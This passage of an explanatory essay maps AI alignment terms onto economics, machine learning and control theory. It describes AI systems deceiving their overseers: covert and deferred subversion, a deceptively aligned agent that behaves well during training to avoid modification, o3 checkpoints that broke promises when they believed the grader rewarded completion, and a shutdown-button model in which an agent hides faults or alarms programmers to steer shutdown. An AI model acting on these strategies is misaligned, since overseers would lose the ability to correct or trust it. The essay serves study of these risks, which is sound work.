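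Rauba and colleagues apply both economic terms to *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its overseers don't share. AI safety researchers had already named two forms of it. In *covert subversion*, which Rauba and colleagues consider simply moral hazard, a system works against its principal now and hides the fact. In *deferred subversion*, which they consider adverse selection, it first builds trust to gain autonomy or wider deployment, then uses them for its own ends. They therefore call both names unnecessary.

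They admit that the distinction is less clear than in economics because "contract" is ill-defined for an AI system. Adverse selection comes before a contract and moral hazard comes after it, so separating them requires knowing when the contract begins. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating a system's public release as the contract. But suppose a company uses a new model for its own research before releasing it, and the model secretly sabotages the work. This is covert subversion, but under their suggestion no contract exists yet. Deferred subversion spans both periods, since the system conceals its goals before release and acts on them afterward.

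Moral hazard is a much broader idea than covert subversion. A miner can idle without planning anything, deceiving anyone or wanting the mine to fail. Every case of covert subversion involves an attempt to hide misconduct, but this claim becomes false if "moral hazard" replaces "covert subversion".

Adverse selection differs from deferred subversion in two other ways. Economists use it to explain how buyers' distrust drives good products out of a market, but a well-aligned model doesn't withdraw from sale when buyers distrust it. A deceptively aligned model also hides its goals because developers could change them, whereas a seller who hides a car's defects isn't trying to stop the buyer from changing the car.

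The strongest argument for the economic terms is that they point to remedies that someone who knows only the newer alignment terms might not think to look for. Economists treat moral hazard with monitoring and payment for results. They treat adverse selection with screening, which gets agents to reveal what they are, and with costly signals, such as a warranty that would be too expensive for the seller of a bad car.

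In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that an advanced AI's willingness to ask for human input might be one such signal of alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more, by its own objective, than a well-aligned one when a person overrules it. They also noted that a misaligned system could fake the signal by asking often about choices that barely affect its objective and acting alone on the rest.

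Developers also have options that employers lack. They can copy a model, run it a thousand times on the same task and read all its parameters. Rauba and colleagues reply that parameters are hard to interpret, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and that checking its work can take longer than doing the task. These are good reasons to expect hidden information to persist, but the paper tests no remedies and doesn't settle what a contract with a language model would look like.

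### Incentives for an unknown agent

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) partly answer that question in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper supported by a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which people with private information will do what the designer wants. An auctioneer, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder but can choose the rules for bidding.

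Economists study incentives without knowing how a brain produces a choice, and Bergemann and colleagues treat AI systems the same way, leaving the systems' inner workings to others. A system's "preferences" may be whatever its training reinforced, or just a compact description of consistent behavior.

In the basic model, a designer faces one agent of unknown *type*. The type covers what the agent prefers, which actions it can carry out and what it can learn about the world. The steps are:

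1. The agent makes a report about its type.
2. The designer recommends what to do and sets a reward for each possible action.
3. The agent learns something privately about the state of the world.
4. The agent acts.

The report can be something other than a statement, such as results on a safety evaluation or an agent's record during a trial period.

The *revelation principle*, a standard result in mechanism design, carries over to this setting. If a designer can achieve an outcome with any set of rules, the designer can also achieve it by asking for the agent's type and recommending actions, with rewards that make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice. To prove this, Bergemann and colleagues work out how each type of agent would behave under the original rules. Under the simpler rules, the designer recommends exactly that behavior for the type the agent reports and keeps the rewards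 the same. An agent that could gain by lying under the simpler rules could have made the same gain under the original ones by imitating another type.

The agent both reports and acts, so its rewards have to secure honesty and obedience together. It might pretend to be less capable, gain more freedom as a result, and then do something dangerous. Rewards that deter lying alone and disobedience alone might still fail to deter the combination.

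*Partial verification* also applies to AI models. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont developed this theory in 1986 for cases where agents can make some false claims but not others. A model that can solve ten programming problems can deliberately solve only three, but a model that can solve only three can't fake solving ten. With three types of model (weak, average and strong), the designer would have to deter six possible lies if any type could imitate any other, but only three if each type can imitate only weaker ones. This advantage applies only to capabilities, because a misaligned model can imitate a well-aligned one in a test.

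Rewards differ from wages because a bonus costs the mine owner money, while raising a number in a training program need not cost anything. If bonuses were free, the mine owner could offer $90 or $90 million and still keep the full $1,500, so there would be no tradeoff between incentives and their cost. Bergemann and colleagues allow rewards of any size, including minus infinity for a prohibited action. They find that a designer can bring about any outcome if rewards are free and unlimited and there are several agents with distinct beliefs about one another, a result they offer as a benchmark. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cap their rewards because large ones can push a language model toward reward hacking or incoherent answers.

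The designer in this model is also unsure about both the agent's preferences and its capabilities, whereas an employer is usually unsure about one thing, such as how hard someone works. The designer must still assign a probability to each type of agent and know every action that any agent might take. Nobody has such a list for a system that may invent new actions. The agent must also care about the rewards, which Bergemann and colleagues add to its other preferences. A system indifferent to the rewards would respond only to limits on what it could do.

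Their model is static, although they point out that one can treat a long series of actions as a single choice. They expect this to be hard to compute, and they leave for future work the case in which a designer changes the rules in response to an agent's actions.

### Agency theory and catastrophic risk

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory counts against some fears about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to a scenario described by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as corporate profits or a low number of complaints to the police, while people gradually lose control over the direction of society. Hanson read this as a prediction that, as AI became more capable, its agency rents and our losses would have to grow so much that we ended up far worse off than before.

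According to Hanson, economists have found that delegation is harder when more of an agent's actions are hidden, when results are noisier and when agents can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in their models tend to be modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage a kingdom. In his view, it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with a less capable manager. He concludes that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is different.

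Two researchers published a reply in 2020 after consulting several economists. Christiano had told them that he expected AI systems to collect ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, and to use the resulting influence later, possibly against people. Agency theory offers little insight into that later use. The miner's rent is $30 whether the miner spends it on food or on explosives to destroy the mine.

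The critics then considered catastrophic accidents, in which an AI system does something its designers never thought of. Economists nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out such accidents. If the miner could get more gold by flooding the next valley, and the owner had never thought of this, a bonus for gold would reward the flooding. Economists could model this, but the critics doubted anyone would learn much from it, because the result follows so directly from the owner's ignorance. Bergemann and colleagues' model doesn't cover such accidents either, because its designer knows every possible action.

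The critics also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two papers. That weakens Hanson's argument considerably. The perfectly rational agents in the literature he relies on mostly work for perfectly rational principals, so the modest rents those agents earn don't show what would happen to a much less capable principal. One reader fairly complained that the critics hadn't described how they searched.

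Some of their other points were weaker. They first wrote that agents will inevitably collect some rents, but weakened the claim after a reader pointed to a standard model in which agents collect none. They also noted that economists usually assume a court will enforce the contract, which may not hold for a very powerful AI. A reader answered that the "contract" in this comparison stands for the system's own motivation, which no court has to enforce.

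Hanson replied that people constantly dismiss economic theory for depending on assumptions, which one could say of any theory. He also denied claiming that the literature was strong evidence against large rents, and said he had only assigned the burden of argument. He is right on the narrower point that agency theory gives no support to the fear of smarter agents. But he also said that Christiano's fear "doesn't fit" with the literature, and economists can hardly have ruled out a situation they have almost never modeled. The critics suggested that military security might offer a closer precedent, because guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were supposed to protect.

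Experiments could be more useful than either side's reading of the literature. In a comment under Hanson's post, one researcher described a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson that gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both agents overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. When Phelps and Ranson changed who knew what, GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior in a more nuanced way, while GPT-4 adhered more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will respond more like the strategic agent of economic theory.

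### Aligned with whom

Most of these comparisons involve a single principal. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society as a whole.

Two of their examples resemble Jha and colleagues' recommender system, which polarizes its audience. If the polarization dismays the developer, the system has failed at direct alignment because its goal was too narrow. If the developer learns of the polarization and continues anyway, the system has failed at social alignment instead.

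Outer alignment is closer to direct alignment than to social alignment, but it is narrower than direct alignment, which also covers cases where a system receives the right goal but carries it out badly. For example, a developer removes race from the data for a program that screens résumés, but the program infers race from names and addresses. Korinek and Balwit classify this as a failure of implementation.

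The economic term for the social alignment problem is *externality*, an effect on other people who haven't agreed to it and who neither receive nor pay compensation. A socially aligned system may still have externalities, because social alignment requires only that someone weigh them as society would. A system that displaces some jobs could be worth having if it creates enough value elsewhere, and a tool for scientific discovery may benefit people who never paid for it.

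Economists can also explain why this weighing is difficult. A *social welfare function* scores outcomes for a whole society. Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and policy B gives them 5 and 4. A utilitarian function adds the utilities and ranks A higher, by 11 to 9. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worse-off person's utility and ranks B higher, by 4 to 1. Kenneth Arrow proved that, given some reasonable requirements, no method except dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a consistent social one. His theorem concerns people's preferences, so it applies whether a machine or a parliament acts on them. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, calling a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees, such as that saving lives is good.

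Korinek and Balwit also warn readers about the word "agent". In economics, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, but they also use the word for anything usefully described as pursuing goals, which is closer to its meaning in AI. A robot that had escaped everyone's control would still be an agent in this second sense, but an economist might ask which principal it acted for.

### Verdicts

None of the economic terms can replace its alignment counterpart in every claim, though most bring something useful with them.

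| Alignment term | Economic term | Verdict | What a translator can bring over |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure of outer alignment | principal-agent problem | partial equivalent, overlapping | the distinction between bad objectives and missing information |
| misspecified reward | incomplete contract | partial equivalent; the economic term implies courts and customs | the search for the best imperfect reward |
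| reward hacking | distortion of effort between tasks | partial equivalent; the economic term is narrower | the case for weaker rewards on what is easy to measure |
| covert subversion | moral hazard | partial equivalent; the economic term is broader | monitoring and rewards for results |
| deferred subversion | adverse selection | partial equivalent, overlapping | screening, with one-sided evidence about capabilities |
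| failure of direct alignment | principal-agent problem | partial equivalent, overlapping | incentives, where designers can't set goals directly |
| failure of social alignment | externality | partial equivalent; the economic term is broader | welfare functions and Arrow's theorem |
| agent | agent | false friend | nothing without a stated principal |

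## Inner alignment and mesa-optimization in the language of machine learning

Economists mostly take an agent's goals as given, so they have little to say about how a trained system ends up with the wrong ones. Machine learning has a more useful concept in *distribution shift*, which occurs when a model meets data unlike its training data. Researchers have long known that models often fail when this happens. The agent that learned to reach red things in mazes where every door was red looks like an ordinary example, since it goes wrong only after someone paints the doors blue. If every failure of inner alignment is like that, machine learning researchers hardly need a separate term for it.

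### Three objectives and two definitions

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues distinguished three objectives. The *base objective* is the criterion used to score the system in training, such as one point for reaching a door. The *mesa-objective* is the objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. The *behavioral objective* is what the system appears to be optimizing, judging by its behavior. Formally, it is the objective that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method of inferring a reward function from behavior, would recover. Even a bottle cap, which does no search, has a behavioral objective, which is to do what it does.

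In these terms, inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so it can't fail at inner alignment, however badly it behaves.

Other people also applied "inner alignment" to models that don't search, so in 2020 Hubinger named the broader idea *objective robustness* and revised the related definitions.

| Term | What the 2020 revision requires |
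|---|---|
| outer alignment | any model that performed optimally on the base objective, with perfect training and unlimited data, would have a behavioral objective that is safe to pursue |
| objective robustness | pursuing the behavioral objective perfectly would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective |
| inner alignment | the same, for the mesa-objective of a mesa-optimizer |
| capability robustness | the system still pursues its behavioral objective well after a distribution shift |

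A system with outer alignment and objective robustness pursues acceptable goals, and one that also has capability robustness achieves them. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, but it applies only to models that perform search. The revision also relaxed the 2019 definition slightly by allowing a mesa-objective to differ from the base objective as long as the difference does no harm.

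Capability robustness is the weak point of Hubinger's definitions. Suppose an agent in a maze keeps walking into a wall. If inverse reinforcement learning treats every action as intended, the agent's behavioral objective is to walk into that wall, and it does so perfectly, so no system could ever fail at its own objective. If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions were mistakes and which reflect an odd preference, and the definitions include no rule for deciding.

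### One agent, two diagnoses

Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving the model's objective out of the definitions. Their *generalization-focused* reading defines outer alignment as rewarding the right behavior on the training data. The remaining problem is ensuring that the model behaves acceptably everywhere else. Hubinger's reading is *objective-focused* because it compares the training objective with the model's own objective.

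A network might skillfully avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong place using only learned reflexes, with no search. Researchers who use "inner alignment" in the generalization-focused sense would call this an inner alignment failure. On the objective-focused reading, it is only a failure of objective robustness, because the network has no mesa-objective.

The objective-focused and generalization-focused readings can also disagree about outer alignment. Suppose designers want an agent to collect a coin that lies at the end of every training level. They could give 10 points for touching the coin or 10 points for reaching the end. Both rewards produce the same scores throughout training, so from the same starting point they produce the same agent. Suppose that agent runs to the end and ignores coins placed elsewhere. On the objective-focused reading, if the designers used the coin reward,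 the reward was right and the agent failed at objective robustness, but if they used the finish reward, the reward was wrong and the failure is one of outer alignment. On the generalization-focused reading, the diagnosis is the same for both, because how a reward would have scored levels that weren't used in training can't have affected the agent.

That seems the better description of an agent whose training is over. But if training continues with coins in random places, the coin reward will correct the agent, while the finish reward will reinforce its mistake. Designers need this distinction, and the objective-focused reading keeps it.

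### The CoinRun experiment

The example comes from an experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for the coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

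An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so any success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They thought the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it run straight past coins.

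Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more random placement reduced it further. The original levels had already varied in layout and difficulty, so variety alone wasn't enough, and the agent needed to train on levels where the coin wasn't at the end.

Langosco and colleagues then asked what the agent had learned to pursue, since "move right" and "reach the end wall" fit its behavior equally well. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Their agents have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The actor had learned to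 move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so it is hard to say what objective the agent as a whole had. They state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Their other environments produced different mistakes:

- An agent that learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers cared about the shape.
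- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which requires keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

### Why competence matters

Langosco and colleagues criticize earlier work on distribution shift for mostly failing to distinguish agents that lose their capabilities from agents that keep them but pursue the wrong goal. They argue that the second failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one risks only accidents.

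*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order and lost points for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

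To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for a goal, or it was following a fixed rule that mapped each observation to an action. They weighed the explanations by how probable each made the path. On a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The method requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't yet settle disputed cases.

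In one such dispute, someone could argue that the CoinRun agent never learned to find coins, which would make its failure an ordinary loss of competence. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if tuning that is brief compared with learning from scratch makes it good at the task. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task in this sense but competently does a different one. One could then test the objection by briefly retraining the CoinRun agent on levels where the coin has been moved and seeing how quickly it improves.

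Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires neither reinforcement learning nor internal search. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model requests the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they then entered 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" They acknowledge that they designed many of their test cases to go wrong, so the cases show that goal misgeneralization happens but not how often.

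Langosco and colleagues first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", then adopted Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", partly so that it wouldn't have two names. The two groups still disagree about how it relates to the older terms. Shah and colleagues equate it with inner misalignment and treat mesa-optimization as one type of it. Langosco and colleagues consider mesa-optimization a separate phenomenon, since either can occur without the other. The 2019 definitions support the second view, because they allow a mesa-optimizer to have the right objective.

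### Shortcuts, underspecification and causal confusion

"Failure under distribution shift" is too broad to replace "goal misgeneralization" because it also covers the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down. Machine learning has several narrower terms that come closer.

*Shortcut learning* means relying on an easy feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. Shortcut learning may also explain why the CoinRun agent learned to run right, which appears to be easier than learning to find a coin. But the term doesn't distinguish the classifier, which gives a wrong answer about a patient, from the CoinRun agent, which carries out a long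 series of well-chosen actions toward the wrong end. "Shortcut" also poorly describes the agent that hoarded keys, because collecting keys had been a necessary step toward its reward.

*Underspecification* means that several solutions fit the training data equally well, so the training score can't determine which one a model learns. Langosco and colleagues note that this is true of CoinRun. But underspecification is a property of the training, while goal misgeneralization is something a trained model does. For example, two agents could train in the same mazes with red doors, and one might learn to seek doors while the other learns to seek red things. The training is equally underspecified for both, but only the agent that learned the unintended goal misgeneralizes.

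A model can also misgeneralize when the training data favors the right goal. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns points for apples, loses points when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in 200-step games, at the expense of apples, even after the monsters were gone. It did this even though its training had rewarded apples and never shields. An agent trained on 100-step games met situations without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

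Inverse reinforcement learning has a related term, *unidentifiability*, which applies when more than one reward function explains the same behavior. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated a harmless kind, in which one function is a rescaled version of the other, from a kind in which the functions call for different behavior in situations that nobody has observed. The coin reward and the finish reward are an example of the second kind. But in inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher can't tell which goal an existing agent has, whereas in goal misgeneralization, training doesn't determine which goal an agent will acquire.

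*Causal confusion* means mistaking something that accompanies the right action, or results from it, for the reason to take it. Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating people, using camera images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on, and then fail to start braking when it drives by itself. The CoinRun agent made a similar mistake by responding to the direction instead of the coin, which caused the reward. Viewing the problem as causal confusion also points to a possible remedy, as Langosco and colleagues suggest that techniques for finding features that stay predictive across many environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

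The term doesn't cover a model that understands the situation and still pursues something else. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user, Alice, always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant knows that Alice would prefer video calls, but it tries to talk her into a restaurant anyway. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. Some people know this and decide not to have children because they want other things. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, but it shows that a system can understand an objective without adopting it.

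### Meta-learning and learned optimizers

"Mesa-optimizer" describes what kind of procedure a network runs, so terms for mistaken goals can't replace it. The nearest older subject is *meta-learning*, in which researchers train a system to learn. Hubinger and colleagues considered two examples of meta-learning the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* describes a network that solved extremely varied environments without retraining for each one, and argues that the network must therefore be running its own learning procedure. Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system that, they claimed, did reinforcement learning itself.

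Meta-learning researchers deliberately train a system to learn. A mesa-optimizer can appear in a system trained for any task that searching helps with, and its designers may not know it is there. The procedures the two systems learn can also differ. A network that has learned to plan its chess moves but retains nothing from one game to the next would be a mesa-optimizer but not a meta-learner. A network that has learned to repeat whatever was last rewarded does learn in a simple way, but it need not search through plans.

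"Learned optimizer" is a misleading translation of "mesa-optimizer". It usually means a trained system that people use to train other models, in place of a hand-written rule for updating their parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call that meta-optimization and say it is not the kind of learned optimization they are interested in, although their title, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, could suggest that it is.

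Translating "mesa-optimizer" into terms of distribution shift also loses one of the worries behind it. Hubinger and colleagues call inner alignment a robustness problem, but say that unintended mesa-optimization is not one. In machine learning, a *robust* system continues to do well on its objective after a shift. If the base objective is a flawed measure of what people want, a system that pursues it effectively in every new environment is robust and may be dangerous for that reason. Designers might prefer a system that does well in a limited domain and doesn't search for ways to raise its score elsewhere.

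### A model that knows it is in training

The hardest case for the older vocabulary is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that nobody changes its goals. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example. Training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, the first two of which are training. If it goes to B in either of those two, an update replaces its goal, and it goes to A from then on.

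| Agent's plan | Visits to B |
|---|---|
| go to B immediately | 1 |
| go to A twice, then to B | 3 |

The deceptive plan is better for an agent that has a goal extending beyond the next update, has some idea of what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end.

Underspecification describes a deceptive agent better than shortcut learning or causal confusion does, since the agent knows exactly what earns the reward. Shah and colleagues compare a model that does what its designers intend with a deceptive one, and point out that both behave identically in training, so the score can't determine which will emerge. They therefore count deception as a possible result of goal misgeneralization.

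There is also a simple argument that deceptive alignment is a failure under distribution shift. If a model behaves well in training and badly afterwards, something must have changed, and a change in what the model encounters is by definition a distribution shift. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a deceptive model would look for signs that training is over, and that its bad behavior would become visible only after a shift or if the model randomly risked misbehaving.

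They reply that the underlying problem is the failure to align the model, which the shift merely exposes. Ordinary models usually tolerate small shifts, but a deceptive one could change its behavior in response to a tiny clue. For example, it might wait until it sees the factors of a number so large that nobody could have factored it during training. To remove all such clues, developers would have to avoid giving the model truly new problems or running it for longer than they did in training.

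A deceptive model might misbehave even without a detectable shift between training and deployment. Suppose the agent in the grid can't tell which episode it is in, so it goes to B with probability 1/2 each time. It has a 3/4 chance of going to B during training, which gives it one visit before it is modified. It has a 1/4 chance of getting through training unchanged, and then expects 1.5 visits in the remaining three episodes. Its expected total is 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125 visits, slightly better than going to B every time. But an agent that randomizes like this misbehaves in most training runs, so developers have a good chance of catching it. A model that behaves perfectly until it is deployed still needs some clue that training has ended.

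The argument from distribution shift is therefore mostly right about when the failure appears, but the remedy it suggests, more varied training data, would not fix a deceptive model. Adding a few levels with moved coins to training largely fixed the CoinRun agent, because an agent that ran to the end scored badly on them. A deceptive model would give the rewarded answer on any new data that it identified as training data. More varied data could even teach it more about what training rewards without changing its objective.

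### Reward-seeking

This was speculation in 2019, but by 2026 researchers could test a related idea in large language models. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be the process that scores the model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor after release. They cite work from 2023 and 2025 for the term "reward-seeker".

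A reward-seeker and a model whose goal is the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave the copies different beliefs about their grader. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second copy's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

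The models were early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believing the grader rewards completion | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding tasks where the grader and users supposedly preferred different styles, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's preference over the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points, and 86 in versions trained to cheat on tests.

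The effect may depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The o3 results also don't establish deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seekers, which seek the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* ones, which seek it to protect some other goal. Only the instrumental kind resembles a deceptively aligned model, and their method doesn't separate the two.

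Reward-seeking is also hard to classify as an inner or outer alignment problem. If the base objective is the grader's score, a model that wants a high score has the goal that its training selected for, and any harm comes from errors in the grading. If it is instead the task that the score was supposed to measure, the model has learned a proxy, which is how Højmark and colleagues describe reward. They warn that widening the training data may not remove the proxy, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader will score well on the new data too.

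More varied training might even make matters worse. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Variety fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior because running right failed on the new levels, but trying to please the grader works in any environment that has a grader.

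Research from 2026 mixes old and new terms. Højmark and colleagues introduce reward-seeking with two examples of models that give right outputs for wrong reasons, the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier. They call the extreme case "deceptive alignment" and credit Hubinger and colleagues. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study which "training pressures" make a model's "traits" more common. Their framework describes those pressures quantitatively, and "trait" is broad enough to include misaligned tendencies without assuming that the model searches or has a single objective.

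Other new terms make finer distinctions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a wider set of motivations that training would favor. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about whether a model is in training or an evaluation and what would be rewarded there.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains of having had too many conversations with people who confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward model. A model that decides against rigging a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

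### Which pairs hold

Together, the older machine learning terms explain most of what happened in CoinRun and how to fix it. They help much less with the unintended search and strategic good behavior that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

| Alignment term | Machine learning term | What the machine learning term leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| inner alignment failure, objective-focused | failure under distribution shift | the objective inside the model | partial equivalent, overlapping |
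| goal misgeneralization | failure under distribution shift | the model's continued competence | partial equivalent; the machine learning term is broader |
| goal misgeneralization | shortcut learning | sustained pursuit of a goal | partial equivalent, overlapping |
| goal misgeneralization | underspecification | which solution the model learns | partial equivalent; it names a common cause |
| goal misgeneralization | unidentifiability of rewards | how training gives an agent its goal | partial equivalent, overlapping |
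| goal misgeneralization | causal confusion | models that understand the intended goal but pursue another | partial equivalent, overlapping |
| mesa-optimizer | meta-learner | search that nobody intended | partial equivalent, overlapping |
| mesa-optimizer | learned optimizer | – | false friend |
| deceptive alignment | failure under distribution shift | the reason for behaving well in training | partial equivalent; the usual remedy doesn't carry over |

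## Corrigibility in control theory and decision theory

A deceptively aligned model behaves well so that its developers leave its goals alone, whereas a corrigible one would let them change its goals or switch it off, even if those goals gave it a reason to stop them. Control theory is the obvious place to look for an older name for corrigibility, since control engineers work on correcting machines. Decision theory may also have one, because the difficulty lies in what an agent has reason to do. The glossaries are little help, and Parallel doesn't recommend the word, so the mathematics in the founding paper is a better starting point.

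### Why a plain utility maximizer fails

Soares and colleagues studied corrigibility in a small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
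2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

The simplest combination scores the agent on its work if the button isn't pressed and on shutting down if it is, so the agent tries to bring about whichever outcome scores higher. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by hiding a fault or raise it to 90% by alarming the programmers. Either trick takes time, which reduces the value of the work to 9.

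| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If the tricks lower the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. The designer would have to match the value of shutting down almost exactly to the value of the work, which changes. For example, an agent that won the lottery could suddenly achieve much more by staying on.

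*Utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, keeps adjusting the shutdown score so that both cases always have the same expected value. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The version that Soares and colleagues tested doesn't achieve this. An indifferent agent writing software for construction machines would violate the fourth requirement by spending no time on making them obey the shutdown button, because the adjustment would compensate it for any failure to stop.

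An indifferent agent can also violate the third. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. Because it plans as if nobody will press the button, and an unpressed button would mean the coin landed heads, it values this plan at 10 and prefers it to watching. Soares and colleagues compare the mistake to one that critics attribute to evidential decision theory, in which people act to get good news instead of good results.

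### What engineers mean by control

In control theory, a system is *controllable* if some finite sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Consider a linear system with n state variables that changes according to

> next x = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. Rudolf Kalman's test is that the matrices B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B must together have rank n, which means that their columns point in n independent directions.

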